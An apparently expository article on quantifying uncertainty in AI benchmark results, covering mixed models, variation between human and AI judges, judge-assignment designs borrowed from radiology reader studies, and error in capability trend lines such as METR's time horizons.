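Mixed models also separate the sources of variation in a score, which a standard error does not. The tested models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. "Penguins in a Table" has questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" has questions about whether arguments are valid. Results varied more from question to question on the penguin task, so extra questions would do more to reduce the uncertainty in that score. On Formal Fallacies, results varied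 more from run to run, so repeated runs would be more useful.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, with three use cases, two of which compare it with t-tests. In the first use case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The framework estimated scores of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and put overall performance midway between them. The average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The two overall figures differ mainly because the first gives each domain equal weight and the second gives each question equal weight. Averaging the two domain scores gives 65.5% without a Bayesian model, with a standard error of about 0.7 points if those two domains are the only ones of interest.

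The second use case compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The t-tests and the Bayesian regression found clear differences on the same two benchmarks, DS-1000 and BoolQ. Neither analysis had a term for individual questions, so neither gained the precision that comes from giving both models the same questions.

The third use case was GAIA, an agent benchmark. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, about ten times on each of 165 tasks, which gave 11,650 results. On most tasks the models either always passed or always failed. A *beta-binomial* regression, which gives each combination of model, task and effort its own success rate, predicted these results better than a regression in which the effects add up. This is more evidence for including interactions, because separate success rates can capture a model doing unexpectedly well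 or badly on a particular task.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compared hierarchical Bayesian regressions with naive intervals, an item bootstrap and the cluster bootstrap. The regressions' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data from the agentic benchmark than those from the cluster bootstrap.

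Stability is useful, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. Partial pooling and priors keep estimates from changing much when data are scarce, and a method that always returned "no effect" would be perfectly stable. A simulation with known effects would be a better test of accuracy. The workshop paper's regressions are implemented in the HiBayES package, so the two studies are not independent evidence for the approach.

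Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* addresses the different problem of related prompts that have no cluster labels. Their Bayesian method groups prompts by the similarity of their *embeddings* (numerical representations of text). On benchmarks that test resistance to adversarial prompts, it reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4–73%. This wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the data.

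### How mixed models fail

A facet with few levels makes some intervals unreliable in any mixed model. *Asymptotic Theory for Restricted Maximum Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2026) simulated count data from ten groups whose effects were not normally distributed. Intervals for effects that differed between groups contained the true value 86–88% of the time. The rate was 94–95% for an effect within groups and, depending on the formula and the group sizes, only 61–83% for the variance between groups. Larger groups hardly improved the between-group intervals.

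With very few judges, it may be better to treat them as fixed effects and limit the claim to those judges. *GIM* (2026) did this with a panel of five judges in an *item response model*, which is closely related to the mixed model. The judges differed in leniency by up to 1.10 logits, enough to raise a 50% pass rate to 75%, but they ranked the models almost identically.

Small samples can also give a variance estimate of exactly zero, in the same situations where mean squares give a negative one. The software then computes the interval as if the interaction did not exist, so an evaluator with three judges might conclude that judges don't matter when the data are too sparse to show whether they do. Bayesian sampling avoids this by averaging over a range of plausible variances, but with few judges the prior largely determines that range.

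HiBayES shows how much a prior can matter. Its first use case assumes that the standard deviation between domains is almost certainly below 0.2 logits, but the coding and reasoning scores are 1.8 logits apart. The prior has little effect on these scores because each comes from more than a thousand answers. However, it makes any estimate of how the model would do in a new domain unreliable, because two domains are too few to outweigh such a strong prior. The 165 tasks in GAIA could outweigh a similar one. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting, to check that it produces believable results. Refitting with a wider prior would also show how much the estimates depend on the prior.

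Some fits never reach a solution. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested the claim that language models do worse when someone changes the names and numbers in familiar maths problems. They had results from 20 models on 100 original problems and 50 variants of each, and fitted a separate regression for each model:

```
Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Id)
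```

`Id` identifies the original problem. Several fits failed to converge, so the team resampled whole problems 2,000 times, refitted the regression each time and discarded fits with warnings. With this method, eight models showed a significant change. The single fits had shown a significant change for two more models, but one of those two fits was degenerate.

The formula has no random slope for `Variant`, so a single fit assumes that the changes affect every problem equally. Resampling whole problems lets the effect vary, which may explain some of the disagreements between the two methods, including those where the single fit converged without warning. A fit can also be wrong even when it converges without warning. Li and Signorelli found that lme4's built-in checks sometimes passed solutions with absurdly large estimates.

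When a regression fails to converge, researchers usually simplify its formula. *Letter and word identification in the fovea and parafovea*, a reading study, first removed correlations between random effects, then slopes for interactions between conditions, and then the slopes with the smallest variances. In an AI evaluation, the last step could remove the model × judge term because four judges are too few to estimate its variance well. The regression would then converge, but the interval would be too narrow.

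The assumption that item difficulties are normally distributed may also be wrong. If most tasks are trivial or impossible, as in GAIA, the difficulties form two groups with few values in between. Plotting the estimated difficulties can reveal such problems. NIST's plots showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the tested models than physics or biology questions. An analyst could account for this difference with a fixed effect for each subject.

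### When clustered standard errors are the better choice

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied coding sessions from 205 repositories, and their main outcomes were skewed shares and indices. Mixed models "converged unreliably", so they used ordinary regressions with standard errors clustered by repository. This was a good choice because they wanted average effects rather than variance components, the sessions were nested in repositories, and 205 clusters are enough for clustered standard errors to work well. These standard errors also do not require the repository effects to be normally distributed.

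A mixed model is more useful when several crossed facets matter at once, or when the evaluator wants to know which facet causes the most error. Both methods are unreliable when there are few judges or repositories, and switching between them doesn't supply the missing information.

Analysts can also fit both a crossed mixed model and a regression with clustered errors. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect AI models' judgments, fitted a crossed mixed model to data from 12 models by REML. Differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variance and differences between models for 2.6%. An ordinary regression with errors clustered by item found effects in the same directions, and the same ones were significant. This agreement makes it less likely that the mixed model's distributional assumptions produced the result. It would be less reassuring if both analyses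 left out the same source of error, such as differences between judges when only one judge scored the outputs.

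## How human and AI judges add uncertainty, and how to assign them

A benchmark can have hundreds of items but rarely has more than a handful of judges, so errors that differ from judge to judge average out slowly. An evaluator can often reduce these errors by changing which judge grades which output, without collecting more ratings.

### Four kinds of disagreement

*Severity* is a judge's general strictness, ν(j), and a *leaning* is extra credit for one model, ν(mj). Judges can also disagree about particular items. This disagreement is part of ν(ij) if it affects every model's output on the item, and part of the residual ν(mij) if it concerns a single output. *Inconsistency*, the difference between one judge's two grades for the same output, is also part of the residual unless judges grade some outputs twice.

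If judge 1 grades both models on item i, the difference between the scores is

X(Ai1) − X(Bi1) = [ν(A) − ν(B)] + [ν(A1) − ν(B1)] + item-specific terms

The judge's severity, ν(1), was in both scores and has cancelled. If judge 1 grades A and judge 2 grades B, it doesn't cancel:

X(Ai1) − X(Bi2) = [ν(A) − ν(B)] + [ν(1) − ν(2)] + [ν(A1) − ν(B2)] + item-specific terms

Now a lenient judge 1 makes A look better, and does so by the same amount on every item.

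| Kind of disagreement | Same judges grade both models | Each model has its own judge |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cancels | Remains, however many items there are |
| Leaning | Remains, and shrinks only with more judges | Remains, however many items there are |
| Particular items | The part common to both models cancels, and the rest shrinks with more items | Shrinks with more items |
| Inconsistency | Shrinks with more ratings | Shrinks with more ratings |

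Small changes to a request can alter an AI judge's grades, even if the judge always gives the same answer to an identical request. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to judges' instructions and measured how much each judge's use of the rating scale changed. They regard a variation below 0.1 as acceptable. A judge may meet this limit on some criteria but not others. When GPT-4o-mini graded summaries, it met the limit for relevance (0.04) and coherence (0.06), but not for fluency (0.60) or factual consistency (0.92).

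Grades can also depend on what else the judge reads in the same session. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) uses a mixed model for AI judges that grade several outputs in one batch. The model includes effects for the preceding item and for being at the start of the batch, plus a random effect shared by the whole batch. Each batch is a cluster, so ten grades from one request give less information than ten grades from separate requests.

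### Physicians who graded HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has unusually extensive data on human judges. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. It used a mixed model with random effects for physicians and criteria.

| Source | Variance | Share |
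|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians add negligible uncertainty to a benchmark with 186 of them, but they would matter in a smaller evaluation. The variance of 0.0043 between physicians corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so a typical physician's pass rate is about that far above or below the average. If one physician graded all of model A's responses and another graded all of model B's, differences in severity alone would give the gap between the models' pass rates a standard error of 9.3 points.

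Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual variance as disagreement over particular cases plus inconsistency. It must also contain real differences in quality, because their model has no term for the case (one response judged on one criterion). Two physicians grading the same case disagree about 22% of the time, which implies a within-case variance of half that, or 0.11. So roughly 0.04 of the residual probably reflects differences in quality, and about 0.11 reflects disagreement.

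Inconsistency could account for much of that 0.11, but the data can't show how much because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw a borderline sample again repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The analysis also has no physician × model term, so it doesn't show whether physicians favour particular models.

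Some of the disagreement seems avoidable. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty came from medicine itself, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Writing clearer items may therefore reduce disagreement more than recruiting more specialized judges would.

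### An example with 200 items and two judges

Suppose two judges both grade models A and B on 200 items, with scores from 0 to 1. The variance components are 0.04 for model × item, 0.002 for model × judge and 0.15 for the residual. Severity cancels, so the standard error of the difference between the models is

SE(A − B) = √(2 × [0.04/200 + 0.002/2 + 0.15/400]) = 0.056

The judges' leanings have by far the smallest variance, but they contribute 63% of the squared error because there are only two judges to average over.

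| Design or analysis | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 2 judges | 0.056 | ±0.110 |
| The same data, ignoring leanings | 0.034 | ±0.066 |
| 400 items, 2 judges | 0.051 | ±0.099 |
| 200 items, 4 judges | 0.042 | ±0.083 |
| Unlimited items, 2 judges | 0.045 | ±0.088 |

If A leads by 0.08, an analyst who ignores leanings will find the lead 2.4 standard errors from zero and call it significant, when the correct figure is 1.4. Doubling either the items or the judges raises the number of ratings from 800 to 1,600, but doubling the judges reduces the error much more. Adding two judges reduces it more than adding unlimited items would.

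These figures treat the variances as known. Two judges provide only one degree of freedom for estimating the variance of their leanings, so in practice the value of 0.002 would have to come from a larger study with similar judges.

### Six ways to assign 800 ratings

More judges need not mean more ratings. If the same judges grade both models' outputs on each item and every judge does an equal share of the work, the standard error for n items, K judges and N ratings per model is

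SE(A − B) = √(2 × [σ²(mi)/n + σ²(mj)/K + σ²(mij)/N])

With N fixed, an evaluator can increase n and K by having fewer judges grade each output. The table compares six assignments with 400 ratings per model. The design with one judge per model uses two judges, and the others use four. Severity and item × judge effects don't fully cancel in every design, so the example gives each a hypothetical variance of 0.01.

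| Assignment | Items | Standard error | What the data can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge on every item | 100 | 0.050 | Severity, leaning and both kinds of disagreement over items |
| One judge per model | 400 | 0.158 | Nothing about the judges, whose effects look like differences between models |
| A random judge for each output | 400 | 0.045 | Severity, leaning and item × judge, but not the residual from model × item |
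| Round-robin, with both outputs on an item going to one judge | 400 | 0.044 | Severity and leaning, but not item × judge from item difficulty, or the residual from model × item |
| Two pairs of judges, each pair on half the items | 200 | 0.046 | The same as every judge on every item |
| 40 items for all four judges, the rest round-robin | 280 | 0.047 | The same, but from fewer shared items |

Giving each model its own judge is by far the worst design. Judges account for 96% of its squared error, and evaluators can't detect the problem from the data because the judge changes whenever the model does. It is easy to adopt this design by accident, for example when a company grades its new model with an updated AI judge and compares the result with an old model's published score.

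Random assignment is nearly as good as round-robin here because differences in judges' severity average out over 400 items. Random assignment would do worse if judges differed more in severity. Round-robin guarantees every judge an equal share of the items, but the evaluator should shuffle the items first. Otherwise, if a benchmark cycles through four topics, a rotation of four judges will give each judge only one topic.

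Using two pairs of judges is perhaps the most useful design. It needs the same 200 items, 400 outputs and 800 ratings as the original two judges, but it reduces the standard error from 0.056 to 0.046 and halves each judge's work. Round-robin is slightly more precise but needs twice as many outputs, which could be expensive if each one takes an agent hours to produce. The best balance depends on the price of each output and rating.

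Partial overlap is common where experts' time is scarce. In *Can computer-aided diagnosis assist in the identification of prostate cancer*, all the readers evaluated a random sixth of the patients, and random pairs of readers evaluated the rest. This limited each reader to about 76 interpretations. British exam boards have similar data, because two or more examiners mark some answers as a routine check. This design is neither crossed nor nested, so the standard formulas don't apply. *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory* (Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a crossed design with missing marks and estimates the variance components separately for each exam question.

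Overlap helps only if the judges are qualified to grade the shared items. Software maintainers, such as those who reviewed AI-written patches for SWE-bench issues, may not know another project well enough to judge its patches.

### Radiology's multi-reader studies

Radiologists have faced the same problem for decades. To compare two imaging methods, they ask several doctors (*readers*) to interpret images of many patients (*cases*). Some readers are better than others, and some do better with one method than with the other. Statisticians developed *multi-reader multi-case* (MRMC) analysis to generalize to new readers and new cases at once. In AI evaluation, readers correspond to judges, cases to items and imaging methods to models.

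Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe the method that Obuchowski and Rockette proposed. The accuracy of reader r with test t is

θ̂(tr) = μ + τ(t) + R(r) + (τR)(tr) + ε(tr)

R(r) is the reader's general accuracy and (τR)(tr) is the reader's advantage with a particular test, which corresponds to a judge's leaning. The errors ε are correlated because all the readers see the same cases. With K readers who use both tests, the variance of the difference between the tests is

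Var = (2/K) × [σ²(τR) + σ²(ε) − Cov₁ + (K − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

Cov₁ is the covariance between one reader's errors with the two tests, Cov₂ that between two readers' errors with the same test, and Cov₃ that between two readers' errors with different tests. The formula omits the variance of R(r) because readers' general accuracy cancels, as severity does. When scores are simple averages, Cov₂ − Cov₃ equals σ²(mi)/n, and the formula reduces to the one for judges and items.

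This version is more general because it needs only one accuracy figure per reader and test. Radiologists often measure accuracy as the chance that a reader rates a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, which can't be calculated for a single patient. Some AI metrics, such as the correlation between predicted and actual rankings, also can't be calculated for a single item, and the same method could work for them.

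Hillis and Schartz analyze a study in which five radiologists examined two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear in the aorta. The average accuracies were 0.941 and 0.897, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.088. They use these data to plan a study with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

| Readers | Cases needed to generalize to new readers and cases |
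|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

With five readers, the study needs only 126 cases if it treats the readers as fixed, but then the result applies only to those five. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a claim about readers in general. With fewer than four, they advise researchers to treat the readers as fixed and say so. The median study in the systematic review *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* had six readers, whereas many AI evaluations use one judge.

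Using separate readers for each test requires more readers and more readings. The planned study would need 20 readers, ten per test, and 135 cases to match the power of eight readers who use both tests on 134 cases. The number of readings would rise from 2,144 to 2,700. Researchers still use separate groups when they have to, for example when readers have trained with only one test. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* includes both designs. One group of four readers read the mammograms with and without contrast, and a second group of four read the MRI scans. Differences in readers' general accuracy can therefore affect the comparison with MRI but not the one between mammograms.

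*Split-plot* designs divide the readers and cases into groups, and within a group every reader interprets every case with both tests. The two pairs of judges in the earlier example are a split-plot design. *Efficiency gain of paired split-plot designs in MRMC ROC studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) shows that such a design can match the power of a fully crossed one with substantially fewer readings, but needs more cases with a confirmed diagnosis. *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs* (Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis) compares three ways of analysing split-plot data and finds that all three have nearly the same power and give intervals with close to the right coverage. AI evaluators could use these designs with existing statistical methods.

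### CyclicJudge

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, tested round-robin assignment with AI judges. Three models held ten conversations on each of MT-Bench's 80 questions, and five AI judges graded every conversation from 1 to 10. Three of the judges were the tested models themselves. These are the average scores they gave:

| Model | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
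|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.10 |

GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen is 2.57 points with GPT-5.2 as judge, 0.42 with Llama and −0.11 with Qwen. The judges' overall severity can't explain these differences, since each judge graded all three models. The nine model-judge averages imply a model × judge variance of about 0.5, so a comparison that used one randomly chosen judge would have a standard error of about one point. Zhu and colleagues note that competitive models often differ by less than half a point.

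Neutral judges would probably agree with each other more than these judges, which were also contestants. A judge's scoring tendencies aren't always biases, either. Qwen, a small and old model, gave all three models nearly the same score, perhaps because it couldn't distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. GPT-5.2 may have favoured itself, but the other judges also ranked it best on average.

With one conversation per question and one judge, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score. That figure includes differences in how severely judges score, so it doesn't apply to the gap between two models scored by the same judge.

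Zhu and colleagues then compared three ways of using five judge calls per question. All five judges can grade one conversation, each of five conversations can go to a randomly chosen judge, or each judge can grade a different conversation. The third method, round-robin, had the lowest variance for every model, roughly 30–35% below that of random assignment.

This reduction applies if the 80 questions are fixed. If they are meant to represent other questions too, variation between questions adds the same amount of variance to both methods. The published variance components then imply that round-robin reduces total variance by only 8–9%. The comparison also counts only the judging, not the conversations, and round-robin needs five conversations where the all-judges method needs one.

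CyclicJudge removes judge bias exactly, but only relative to the average of the five judges used. Zhu and colleagues define bias as a judge's deviation from that average, and the deviations add up to zero when each judge does an equal share of the judging. Five other judges could have a different average, so an analyst generalizing to other judges must still include σ²(mj)/5 in the error.

### Prompt wording, temperature and repeated calls

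With AI judges, an evaluator also chooses the wording of the instructions and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a model's outputs vary by chance. Messing had three judges grade each of the 141 safety responses with five wordings and three temperatures, eight times per combination. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

Item × judge interactions accounted for 43.9% of the variance in single verdicts. They accounted for a smaller share of the variance in the average rating because this disagreement partly cancels over 141 responses. Prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges agreed on most responses and disagreed on a small number of borderline cases.

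Messing used the components to predict the effect of other designs. Using only one judge would increase the variance by 106%, and doubling the number of items would reduce it by 38.7%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each. Adding two more wordings and grading everything eight times would cut it by only another 3%, at about 13 times the cost.

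Using better judges did not reduce disagreement. In a separate check with three frontier models as judges, the item × judge share was 60.6%, compared with 28.3% for three open-weight models. These percentages depend on the scale of analysis. On the logit scale, the original 44% becomes 87%, because 94% of the verdicts were "safe" and that scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

The study doesn't estimate how much judges favour particular models. The 141 responses came from four models, but Messing treats each response as a separate item. If a judge favoured one model's style, the effect would appear as item × judge disagreement. Adding items would not remove this bias, so the study may overestimate the benefit of doubling them when comparing models.

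Messing also compared AI verdicts with human ones on 50 responses about political institutions. With a single judge, wording and temperature, accuracy against the majority of nine human raters ranged from 66% to 84% and averaged 76.3%. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80%. That was more accurate than 73% of the single set-ups, and an evaluator without human ratings would not know which single set-ups were better.

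### The AI Security Institute's autograder framework

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out the UK AI Security Institute's joint regression for models' scores and judges' biases. They call AI judges *autograders*. For ratings with ordered levels, the regression predicts a hidden score from terms such as

β(grader) + β(model) + β(grader, model) + β(item) + β(grader, item)

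The grader term estimates severity, and the combined terms estimate leanings and disagreement over items. An analyst can add output length to test whether graders reward long answers. With several human and several AI graders, the regression treats each grader's severity as a draw from a distribution for its type. It then estimates the average difference between human and AI graders and the variation within each group.

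The framework can also explain a low agreement score. *Krippendorff's alpha*, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In one simulated example, alpha was below zero but rose substantially once the scores were adjusted for each grader's severity. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better but had used different parts of the scale. That kind of disagreement is harmless to a ranking when the same panel grades everything being ranked.

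The evidence that an autograder favours its own model is that it scores that model higher, relative to a rival, than other judges do. Detecting favouritism therefore takes more than one judge.

All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but say nothing about how large real judges' biases are.

### Whether a panel of AI judges is a random sample

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) treats two human and seven AI raters of Chinese essays as a random facet, meaning a sample from a larger population of raters. That population is hard to define, because four of the AI raters were versions of ChatGPT and two were versions of Gemini. Seven unrelated AI raters might have disagreed more.

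Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the design-effect formula the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

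Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with a known better answer. Each judge was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. The errors of ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of only about 0.2, but these judges were far less accurate.

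Correlated votes can make a difference look significant when it isn't. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers with ten votes on each. On one type of question, the difference was significant in 79% of draws when the test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when the votes on each pair were averaged first.

Shared errors don't invalidate the formula for SE(A − B), however. If all the judges misjudge one particular output, the error counts towards σ²(mi), and its effect shrinks as the evaluator adds items. But a bias shared by all the judges, such as a preference for long answers, counts as signal. The standard error therefore doesn't cover the difference between AI judges and human experts.

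AI judges can share much of their error. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school maths lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of trained human raters. Combining the models' ratings made them less aligned with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error in predicting learning, so the models shared most of the error, and adding more models would not have removed it.

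A panel of AI judges can therefore represent at most similar AI judges, not experts. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted labels. To compare models A and B, an evaluator could have experts grade both models' outputs on a random subset of items, then compare the experts' preference for A over B with the panel's.

Such a check needs many items. If the panel's A − B difference on an item deviates from the experts' with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate of the panel's shared leaning from 50 items has a standard error of 0.07. That is larger than the standard error of 0.056 for the whole comparison with two judges and 200 items. The experts would also add their own leanings.

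## Uncertainty in trends over time

To measure how fast AI is improving, researchers usually plot many models' scores against their release dates and fit a line. The slope is the estimated rate of progress. Some errors that greatly affect a single score don't affect the slope, but another source of error remains no matter how many items the benchmark contains.

### What makes up the error in a slope

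Suppose model m's average score is

X̄(m) = α + βt(m) + d(m) + ν(I) + ν(mI) + e(m)

Here t(m) is the model's release date and β is the true rate of progress. The *scatter*, d(m), is how far the model's true ability lies above or below the line. As before, ν(I) is the average easiness of the items used, and ν(mI) is any extra advantage they give to model m. The last term, e(m), is chance variation between runs. Least squares estimates the slope as

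b = [sum of (t(m) − t̄) × X̄(m)] / S, where S = sum of (t(m) − t̄)²

The deviations t(m) − t̄ sum to zero, so anything that changes every score by the same amount cancels out. These invented scores are for four models released a year apart.

| Items used | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Slope per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 40 | 60 | 55 | 75 | 10 |
| Harder for every model | 30 | 50 | 45 | 65 | 10 |
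| Better suited to the newest model | 40 | 60 | 55 | 85 | 13 |
| Better suited to the oldest model | 50 | 60 | 55 | 75 | 7 |

A harder set of items lowers the trend line without changing its slope. Items that favor one model do change the slope, especially if that model is the earliest or latest.

With the original items, the year-1 model is 7.5 points above the fitted line and the year-2 model is 7.5 points below it. If those gaps are real differences in ability, testing the models on a million items would measure the gaps more precisely but not remove them. A different set of four models would have different gaps and give a different slope. The usual regression formula uses the gaps to estimate the slope's standard error, which is 3.5 points per year here. Four models leave only two degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for the slope is 10 ± 15 points per year.

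That formula misses one kind of model × item interaction. Models may improve quickly on some items and hardly at all on others, so a benchmark with many fast-improving items has a steeper line. Such items tilt the whole line, which leaves the gaps around it unchanged. Giving these item-specific trends their own variance, the variance of the slope with n items and K runs per item is

Var(b) = σ²(item trends)/n + [σ²(d) + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(run)/(nK)] / S

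The next table uses hypothetical variances, in squared percentage points. The first three designs have four models released a year apart, and the last has two models at each date.

| Source | Variance | 100 items, 1 run | 100 items, 10 runs | Unlimited items | 100 items, 1 run, 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific trends | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Other model × item | 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
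| Runs | 800 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Scatter of models | 36 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Standard error of slope | | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Doubling the number of models reduces uncertainty here more than unlimited items would. Evaluators can write more items, but they don't control how many models companies release.

### What an interval for fixed models leaves out

A bootstrap that resamples items and runs but not models treats the models as fixed, so it includes the first three sources of error but leaves out scatter. In the example with 100 items and one run, its standard error would be 1.9 points per year instead of 3.3.

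The smaller figure is correct for a claim about the line through those four models. But most people read a trend as a statement about AI progress or as a forecast, so it matters how far the next model might fall from the line. With a scatter of 6 points, a forecast for one new model would have an interval of about ±12 points even if the line were known perfectly.

To include every source, an analyst can resample both models and items, or fit a mixed model such as

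```
score ~ date + (1 + date | item) + (1 | model) + (1 | model:item)
```

The term `(1 + date | item)` lets the trend over time differ between items, and `(1 | model)` lets individual models fall above or below the trend. Both approaches still treat models as independent, which is doubtful when several are successive versions from one company.

The choice of models can also bias the slope. Many trend lines use only models that set a record when they were released. A record score is partly due to luck, as in the winner's curse. If recent scores are noisier than older ones, this luck inflates the recent end of the line more.

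### METR's time horizons

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of this kind. It is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In March 2026, METR described a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with between one and 20 similar tasks in each. Each model typically made eight attempts at a task. For every model, METR fits the curve

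P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Tasks from one family are related, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single-task family, instead of 16 times. Removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

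METR computes the intervals with the hierarchical bootstrap described earlier, which draws families, then tasks within them, then attempts. For each resample, it recomputes the weights and refits the curve, separately for each model. METR (2026) published these estimates in January, when it introduced the suite, Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | 50% horizon, minutes | Interval, minutes |
|---|---|---|
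| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

The intervals extend about a factor of two in each direction. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with the intervals.

The intervals grow much wider when models can do most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite took longer than 30 hours, so the suite provided little evidence about where the model's success rate would fall below 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* later reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.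 Only five of the 228 tasks took at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

More attempts at each task would not reduce the uncertainty much. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found in a reanalysis of 26 models that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures. If attempts at tasks of the same length were independent, METR's curves would predict about 60%.

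A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's estimate from 12 hours to just over seven, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, including one where Opus 4.6 always succeeded and its predecessor always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the change mainly reflects how noisy a small set of tasks can be. The drop is a model × item interaction, and it affects the newest point on the trend line.

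The choice of curve also matters most for the newest models. Occasional failures on very short tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which can increase the task length at which it predicts 50% success. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A version with the same slope (β) for every model best predicted results on held-out task families.

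### Errors in the human times

The people whose completion times set the task lengths have a similar role to judges. If they are slow or unfamiliar with a task, the error affects every model's result on that task. METR's bootstrap treats their times as exact.

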